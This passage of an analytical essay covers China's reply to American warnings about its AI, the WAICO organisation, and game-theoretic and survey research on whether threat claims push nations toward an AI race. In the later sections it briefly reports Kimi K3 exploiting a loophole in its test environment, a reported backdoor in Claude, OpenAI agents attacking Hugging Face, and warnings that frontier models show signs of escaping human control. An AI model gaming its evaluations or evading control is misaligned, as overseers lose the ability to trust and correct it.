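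The complaint about confrontation and malicious competition is a response to American accusations and penalties. In April, when the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing from American AI laboratories, Guo called the charge "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). On September 8 the three American security agencies published their advisory on distillation, and the commerce ministry responded the next day (the text is in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds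 to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026)). Guo spoke five days later, shortly before Xi's trip to Washington, so his audience probably included the White House and American companies that would like to sell more to China.

Guo blamed Washington for the lack of global rules by saying that threat narratives disrupt governance. The audience for this message includes European and Asian governments that the US asks to join its coalitions, and Guo was in effect telling them that American warnings are an obstacle to the rules many of them want.

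Guo's last claim was that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". The country is the US. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Bessent said in a May interview, reported by Reuters, that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then take them to the rest of the world. The enterprise is most likely Anthropic, whose chief executive had just proposed how the whole industry should slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that compared the three American executives' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

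This is the most persuasive part of the reply, and many people outside China agree with it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai in July that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the claim is an argument for including China, and it would be just as true if every American warning about China were accurate.

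### The institutions Beijing proposes

China had a plan for global rules well before this quarrel. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The initiative sets out principles on development, security and governance. It calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and supports discussion within the UN of a new international institution to govern AI. Guo's remarks in 2026 closely follow these principles.

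Beijing next turned to the UN General Assembly, which in July 2024 adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. The resolution passed by consensus and had 143 co-sponsors, the Chinese delegation (2024) told the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That September China and Zambia hosted a meeting at the UN on the same subject, and China presented a ten-action plan covering infrastructure, training, data and safety.

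China followed with a broader Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. Trump's plan was about how the US would win the AI race, while China's has 13 points on what countries should do together, including sharing infrastructure, agreeing on technical standards, and exchanging information about threats to AI safety. The Chinese plan is not binding and sets no limits on how powerful AI systems may become.

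At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). WAICO is the most concrete part of China's plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026).

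By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6 (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first to ratify it, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The Russian government's acceptance took effect on November 26 (Klerk.ru, a Russian business site). But Guo was still talking in November about getting the organization up and running, so it had no record of work yet.

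The membership shows whom the plan appeals to. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 countries that had joined by August:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
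| Europe | 3 | Serbia, Belarus, Georgia |

The list includes no country from the G7 group of rich democracies or the European Union. India and Thailand are also missing, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China accounts for a large share of those people. However, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are significant members, so WAICO includes major democracies as well as authoritarian governments.

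According to SESEC, a council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries gain access to AI, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on governance. None of these priorities would require anyone to test a frontier model or report a serious accident. WAICO therefore addresses the charge that rich countries monopolize AI much better than it addresses the warnings about loss of control.

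Xi attached specific offers to the launch. Over five years China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and work with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centers for applying AI. It will also give 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). A thousand places a year is a small number for more than a hundred countries. A course that China ran in Shanghai in June 2025 with the chemical weapons organization had 39 trainees from 28 countries (the Chinese delegation).

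China also gains from this. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese models and buy from Chinese suppliers may end up using Chinese standards, though SESEC calls that an open question. On July 16 a CCTV reporter asked the foreign ministry about claims that China was courting the Global South to gain dominance, and about The Economist's claim that Chinese open-source AI was a trap (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026)). Beijing has made a similar complaint about Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips. A country that uses an open-weight model can keep its copy if relations with China go bad, so this dependence is weaker than dependence on imported chips.

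Chinese officials say that WAICO will support the UN and not compete with it. On July 17, a Chinese reporter asked Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, how the two would relate. Lin said that China was committed to governance under the UN framework but did not explain which body would do what. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, justified the new organization on the grounds that AI governance is fragmented and developing countries are poorly represented in it. WAICO may well improve representation, but it is less clear how adding another organization would reduce fragmentation.

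### The American alternative

The Trump administration rejects the idea behind all these proposals. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Kratsios argued that countries should govern AI as sovereign states, and said a fixation on existential risk was one of the obstacles to progress. ETV Bharat reported that on the day of Guo's rebuke, Trump compared worries about AI to a "global warming scam" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

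Washington prefers to work with partners it chooses. An executive order in July 2025 set up a program to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, so that other countries would build on American technology. The US also leads Pax Silica, a coalition for secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. India joined in February 2026, according to the Financial Express article *What is WAICO?*. Xiao writes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica.

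There are serious arguments for the American approach. A small group of allies can agree faster than the whole UN, and it can enforce its rules because its members make most of the world's advanced chips and chipmaking tools. American officials also worry that authoritarian governments would use a global body to spread rules that suit them. Trump's AI Action Plan told the government to counter Chinese influence in international organizations, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which is a reasonable worry given the evidence from Xinjiang.

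The US and China build nearly all the most capable models, but Pax Silica leaves out China and the US is not in WAICO, so neither group could by itself make rules for both countries' laboratories. China Daily's editorial said that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", and the same is true of one without the US.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, to which both countries belong, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance between governments. At the launch of the dialogue, Ma Zhaoxu, China's vice foreign minister, called their creation a significant step forward (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The panel summarizes evidence and does not prescribe policy. Both mandates exclude military AI, so neither body can discuss the danger that most worries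 the US government.

### Beijing's own warnings about AI

Chinese officials and scholars have warned about loss of control in terms close to Amodei's. On September 14, the day of Guo's rebuke, the authorities released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory safeguards. In it, they warned that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown because of essentially the same process, in which AI helps to build better AI. The framework is guidance rather than law, but Chinese companies will read it carefully because it comes from the government.

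The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning on November 16. Its essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a sudden and very fast growth in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), cautions that some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

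Chinese leaders differ from Amodei mainly in what they think should be done about AI's risks. According to CNA, they treat AI as a powerful technology that governments can manage with standards, regulation and supervision. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, and early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. China puts legal duties on developers and uses state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, but it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Brian Tse, the head of the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them.

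Beijing also describes American AI as a danger. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI (China Daily, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Jiang opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" and warned that giving algorithms power over life and death risked a "technological runaway". Jiang also said that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

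Jiang's remarks resemble Amodei's argument with the countries reversed. Both Jiang and Amodei say that a rival with a lead in AI would use it to dominate others, and that the technology might also escape control. A case from the summer fits Beijing's own idea of a threat narrative even more closely. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao. Chinese authorities may have been right about the flaw, but they publicly described an American product as dangerous and a restriction followed, which is the pattern Guo criticizes in Washington.

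China's record on military AI also complicates Jiang's call for human control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the US, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for the responsible military use of AI, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the US joined the declaration. China does take part in UN discussions on the subject. In June its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told one meeting that military use of AI was an irreversible trend and that China gave priority to preventing risks (Fudan University (2026)).

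### Does the reply answer the charges?

In the September 14 remark, Guo objected to the effect of making claims like Amodei's about China but did not contradict them. Guo did not say that China would refrain from using a lead in AI against other countries, that Chinese laboratories handle their strongest models safely, or that the government would not use better AI for repression. A claim can harm diplomacy and still be true, so the remark gives no reason to believe that the American warnings are false.

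Other Chinese statements come closer to an answer. On distillation, the commerce ministry has given a real one by saying that the practice is widespread in both countries. On safety, Guo listed China's laws, policies and ethical rules, and the new framework is evidence that officials take the problem seriously. But these show only what the government asks of its companies, not what the companies do, and public tests of Chinese models' safeguards give grounds for doubt. There are also signs of trouble beyond misuse. DeepSeek researchers, including the company's founder, wrote in a recent paper that the behavior of AI agents can be untrustworthy, and the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to The Korea Times.

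Beijing has responded to concerns about military power and repression with principles and denials. It could support its case by publishing how its armed forces keep people in charge of AI weapons, or by letting foreign experts test its strongest models. The US has not opened its military programs either, so China's lack of openness does not by itself show bad faith. But Beijing has more reason than other governments to provide evidence, because it wants others to stop describing it as a threat.

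Beijing may still be right that threat narratives stop governments from agreeing on rules. If so, people should be careful about spreading them even when they are partly true. The UN's record gives Beijing's claim only limited support. American officials had been describing Chinese AI as a danger, and restricting China's access to chips, since at least 2022. The General Assembly still adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and the Chinese one on AI capacity that July, both by consensus. A year later it created the scientific panel and the dialogue, also by consensus.

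The clearest American obstruction came in February 2026, when the assembly voted on the panel's members. Only the US and Paraguay voted no, while 117 countries voted yes. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, an objection that doesn't depend on whether China is a threat. The panel went ahead anyway. WAICO also grew from 29 members to 38 in the months when the argument over threat narratives was most intense. Chinese officials can hardly cite these successes and also claim that threat narratives have stopped progress on governance.

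Some of the UN's weaknesses have little to do with the rivalry. Its resolutions on AI are not binding, its new bodies have no power to inspect laboratories, and a few companies hold most of the expertise. Threat narratives probably do more damage where agreement depends on Washington and Beijing alone. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying made a version of this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu said that AI could beat humankind if countries faced it separately, and blamed the American technology blockade for the poor prospects of cooperation (China Daily's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025)). Fu was blaming a policy rather than rhetoric, though, and China would have objected to the chip controls even if American officials had announced them without mentioning a Chinese threat.

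China's refusal to slow down weakens another part of its reply. Beijing sees the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, with some reason, since Amodei also wants tighter chip controls on China. But Beijing has not proposed a slowdown on its own terms. The *Qiushi* essay does not call for one, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. If the authorities are right that AI is speeding up its own development, regulators who update a framework once a year may not keep up.

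China's defenders can say that its companies are months behind, so slowing them would do little to reduce the danger at the frontier. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, went further, suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times, though he acknowledged a need for balance. This is a poor argument for haste, because Chinese developers can learn from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face without repeating it, provided that companies share what they know. Trump also refuses a slowdown, so Beijing is no less cautious than Washington on this point, but it is less cautious than its own warnings would justify.

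Some Chinese scholars have criticized Beijing's approach to the talks. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, wrote on September 3 that China had consistently asked for substantive technical talks on AI with the US instead of politicized ones. But China had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives, Xiao wrote, which left the US to shape most of the story and many of the proposed topics. In May, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had noted that neither government had fully disclosed its plans for the talks. They were more critical of Washington, which they said followed a "binary logic" of keeping its dominance and stopping China from catching up.

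Xiao's criticism is more damaging because Xiao accepts much of Beijing's complaint. In the same article, Xiao asks both governments to tone down accounts that treat every AI development as strategic rivalry, and to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Xiao also faults Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. But Beijing could have objected to the American account of the rivalry and still stated its own aims. By early September it had told developing countries in detail what it would give them, down to the number of training places, but had published no comparable list of what it wanted to settle with the US.

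## What threat claims do to the willingness to cooperate

Beijing complains that threat narratives make it harder for governments to agree on rules for AI. Research on parts of this question, using game theory, laboratory experiments and surveys, gives the complaint some support but also suggests that some frightening claims make cooperation easier. Much depends on whether people come to fear losing to the rival or a disaster that would hit both countries.

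### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own safety can make its rival feel less safe. The rival arms in response, and both end up more afraid than before, even if neither meant to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In a classic 1978 account, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress alarms the neighbors less than a tank division does because it cannot be used to invade them.

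AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a rival cannot tell from outside which it is doing. Chip controls also worsen the security dilemma. They gave Beijing more reason to build up its own chip industry, and American officials can then cite that effort as evidence that China wants to overtake the US. In another article, Xiao argues that talk of an AI "race" changes how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship, and so risks deepening the mistrust.

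The security dilemma describes states that mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, the other is right to be afraid, and a policy of reassurance could leave it exposed. Chinese hackers spent years inside American infrastructure, which gives Washington reason to doubt that its fear is all a misunderstanding.

### A game between two countries

Suppose that two countries each decide once, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race toward far more powerful AI or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. The other results depend on five numbers:

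- W is the gain from winning the race.
- L is the loss if the rival wins.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe that hits both countries, such as losing control of AI.
- s is the chance of catastrophe if only one country races.
- r is the chance of catastrophe if both race, which is higher than s.

If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect (1 − s)W − sC. The country that paused can expect −(1 − s)L − sC, because a catastrophe would hit it too. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and each can expect (1 − r)(W − L)/2 − rC.

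A mutual pause is stable if neither country would do better by breaking it. Keeping the pause is worth 0 and breaking it is worth (1 − s)W − sC, so the pause holds if:

(1 − s)W ≤ sC

L does not appear in this condition, because a country whose rival is pausing is in no danger of losing.

Mutual racing is stable if a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. That means (1 − r)(W − L)/2 − rC must be at least −(1 − s)L − sC. Moving the L term to the left and the C terms to the right gives:

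(1 − r)(W − L)/2 + (1 − s)L ≥ (r − s)C

The left side is what a country gains by joining the race instead of letting its rival win, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra risk it creates by joining.

This example uses the invented values W = 10, C = 100, r = 0.2 and s = 0.1. A mutual pause is stable because (1 − s)W, which is 9, is less than sC, which is 10. The table gives a country's expected result for two values of L.

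| Its choice | Rival pauses | Rival races, L = 10 | Rival races, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −19 | −28 |
| Race | −1 | −20 | −24 |

If L is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so the two countries can pause without trusting each other. If L is 20, pausing is still better when the rival pauses, but racing is better when the rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do. Racing leaves a country 1 worse off than pausing if the rival pauses, and 4 better off if the rival races. A country should therefore pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 80 percent likely to pause.

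When L rises above 12, pausing is no longer the obvious choice and depends on trust. Racing is no safer or more profitable above that point. The only difference is that the countries believe losing would be worse, so a claim that raises only L can cause this change.

A shared belief in a high C, by contrast, favors pausing. With L at 20, pausing becomes the better choice again, whatever the rival does, once C passes 140. In this example, offsetting one extra point of L takes five extra points of C, so a speech that makes both dangers sound worse could still make the countries more likely to race.

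Claims about the prize matter too. If the value of winning, W, rises above about 11, a country gains by racing against a rival that has paused, and the mutual pause collapses. With W at 12 and the loss from being beaten, L, at 20, both countries race and each can expect to lose about 23, whereas each would have got 0 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. American officials have emphasized both the prize and the harm from losing it.

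Rival governments also hear public claims about threats. If Chinese leaders hear American officials describe losing the AI race as catastrophic, they may conclude that the US is bound to race and decide to race themselves. Chinese warnings about American dominance can have the same effect in Washington.

None of this shows whether a particular claim is true. If the harm from losing really were 20, leaders who wrongly put it at 10 would pause against a racing rival and end up with −28 instead of −24.

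### Four outcomes of a race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyze a more detailed game and argue that a pause can be in a country's own interest. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute would welcome that conclusion, so the paper's assumptions deserve a close look.

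In their game, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk. One of the two always wins in the end, so a pause makes the contest safer but does not call it off. A safe win is worth 1, and everything else is relative to that. Four parameters then determine the result:

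- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.

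The winner's advantage plays the same role as L in the simpler game. Depending on the four parameters, the two states end up in one of four situations.

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

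According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty move from Preemption to Trust when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and to Safe Harmony when it is about 8.9 times as bad. If a safe loser would keep 30 percent of the prize, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty, with the winner still taking everything, lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Insisting that superintelligence is close therefore pushes countries toward a race, and so does insisting that the first country to get it will rule the world.

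A wider capability gap makes the leading state more willing to pause, because its lead allows it to, but makes the lagging state less willing. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two equal states are in the Trust situation, while two states are in Subversion when one has a lead that would give it an 80 percent chance of winning an even contest.

This bears on Amodei's plan to widen the American lead and then use part of it to slow down. In an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha called Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" and argued that the model offers a different way out, in which the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Cutting off the laggard's chips does not make it more afraid. The model's formulas support Sinha's claim that a wider gap makes the laggard keener to race.

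Amodei could still defend the plan, because a very wide lead limits the harm the laggard can do. With the 80 percent lead, a frontrunner that pauses loses to a racing laggard slightly more than half the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent. With a 99 percent lead, it loses about 4 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. Nobody knows whether a lead of six to nine months is more like the 80 percent lead or the 99 percent lead.

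The forerunner of this work is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, rival teams could choose any level of safety and were tempted to skimp on it to win. The danger grew with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much each knew about the others' progress. The model also assumed that a catastrophe could never be worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption and reduced the choice to racing or pausing, and the Trust and Subversion situations appeared. Anyone who says that nothing else would matter if China won is in effect making the 2013 assumption again.

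Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, citing the 2023 open letters, Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international AI safety summits. Most of that evidence is from before 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The warnings that Chinese authorities and *Qiushi* published in the autumn of 2026 are better evidence that China is taking the risk more seriously.

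### Does joining a race add to the danger?

Other theorists reach gloomier conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the catastrophe as a shared loss that cancels out when each side compares its options, so the fear of coming second determines what each side does. The same happens in the simple game above if r equals s. A country that thinks the rival will cause the catastrophe anyway has no reason to hold back.

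The disagreement is therefore over how much a second racer adds to the danger. There are good reasons to think it adds something. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, an effect the usual case for racing leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race also shortens the time left for safety research and encourages secrecy.

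*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The companies race if that risk is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is stable. Holding back is harder to sustain when companies can hide new abilities for a while, because a company that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

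Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think the results might apply to the US and China. In their cooperative outcome, a company that is ahead slows down while the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up. The leader accepts this because the alternative is a shared disaster. If the results do apply to the two countries, it would be hard to persuade Amodei or Trump to accept this kind of restraint, because both want the US to stay ahead.

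### Experiments on racing and hostile language

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants were paired in a game in which each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

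The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents' unsafe choices. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was statistically weak.

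This fits the idea that fear of falling behind leads people to cut corners. But the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the setback in their game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the game did not test how people behave when a disaster would hit both sides.

Hostile language is a separate issue from threat claims. In a September 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci criticized how Amodei had written about China and called it unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after such descriptions. Falcucci cited, without naming it, a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The description matches *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025).

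Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2018 and analyzed the answers of 908. They all read that the terrorist group ISIS was a serious threat, and that American military and intelligence chiefs thought the US needed Iran's help to defeat it in Syria. They also read about a fictional senator who had once opposed working with Iran but now supported it.

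The experiment varied what the senator had said earlier about Iran. In one version, the senator had said only that the US should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, the senator had called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and likened any agreement with them to an agreement with the devil. When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language lowered average support for cooperation from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale, and the estimated share of people strongly in favor from 20 to 9 percent. The effect was smaller when the senator was a Democrat.

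The experiment is good evidence that demonizing a rival reduces the willingness to cooperate with it, even when cooperation would serve national security. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because calling China authoritarian and a Chinese lead a grave danger is much milder than comparing a government to the devil. The control group also read a hostile statement, a flat refusal to cooperate, so the experiment measured the effect of vilification and not of a warning. It also tested the public and not the leaders who make the decisions, as Falcucci acknowledged.

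Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to the AI dispute in a 2018 survey experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
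- A third article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, but this does not show that race framing is harmless. The people who read no article had also read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of that idea. The Hawking article's failure also suggests that warnings about a shared catastrophe do not always change opinions, and that the wording or the messenger may matter.

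### What voters say about the trade-off

Polls suggest that fear of China sways some Americans, but not most. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent said yes, 14 points more than before. A rise in L would produce this kind of shift.

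Other polls present the trade-off directly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that, after reading arguments against mandatory safety standards, 78 percent of 1,007 likely voters chose the standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. The institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, and its wording may have increased support for the standards. Still, groups with opposite aims have found in their polls that most voters do not put speed first.

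People's beliefs about who is ahead may matter more than their opinions about the race. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of American adults in late June, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. Respondents named China rather than the US as the more advanced country by three to one, though many were unsure. Tests of the two countries' models, however, suggest that the US is ahead.

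In the Leuven model, the laggard has the stronger reason to race. If people in the leading country mistakenly believe their country is behind, both countries may behave like laggards. Politicians who exaggerate Chinese progress to win support for AI investment could therefore make a pause harder, even if they say nothing hostile about China.

### When fear has led to agreements

There is also a good case that threat claims make states more willing to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the US and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The fear gave their leaders a stronger reason to act, and within a year the two countries had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

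Hostile words did not prevent agreement during the Cold War either. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it in 1987, an example Ghosn and Bayram themselves mention. A defender of Amodei could add that the US had meanwhile placed new missiles in Europe, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. Anthropic expects a large American lead to have a similar effect on Beijing.

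The two cases are not equally strong evidence that threat claims help cooperation. In 1962 the main fear was of a war that would destroy both countries, which is a fear of a high C. The 1987 treaty is a better example of hostile rhetoric followed by cooperation, but a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had taken power between the rhetoric and the treaty and wanted to cut military spending. Reagan changed too, and said in Moscow in 1988 that the phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. The treaty shows that leaders can cooperate after using harsh language, but it doesn't show that the language helped.

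Something like the 1962 effect appeared in AI in the spring of 2026. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the two leaders met in Beijing, used alarm about AI as a reason to talk to China. It pointed out that new American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. It added that Chinese models would probably soon do the same, and that a model from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

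Fear of China can also lead people to want an agreement. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the US regulated itself, nothing would force China to do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A 2024 poll reported by TIME suggests a similar preference. Fifty percent of American voters wanted to use the US lead to stop any country from building very powerful AI, while 23 percent wanted to build it as fast as possible to beat China.

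But people who want an agreement may still doubt that it would work. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. In the simple game, these people might prefer a mutual pause but doubt that the rival would pause, and when L is high, that doubt is enough to make racing the better choice. Claims that the rival is dangerous may increase demand for a treaty while reducing the trust needed to make one.

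A common danger does not always unite people. Miao, Liu and colleagues, in *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, found that pandemics and earthquakes encouraged cooperation between groups when people did not think resources were scarce. These disasters are only a rough guide to AI, but compute is scarce and the US is keeping much of it from China. A shared fear of losing control of AI may therefore do less to bring the two countries together than it otherwise would.

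Falcucci suggests keeping the warning but changing its subject. Negotiators could begin with what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, rather than with a contest between democracy and autocracy. The game partly supports this advice, because a shared belief in a high C makes pausing more attractive without making the rival look worse. But changing the subject does not remove any real danger the rival poses, and officials who believe in that danger will still have to justify export controls and defense spending to the public.

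### What the models leave out

In all these games the players already know what winning, losing and catastrophe are worth. The games can show what follows if leaders come to believe that losing would be worse, but not whether a speech or an essay would persuade them. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. The results could be different if American leaders took loss of control much less seriously than Chinese leaders did, or the other way round.

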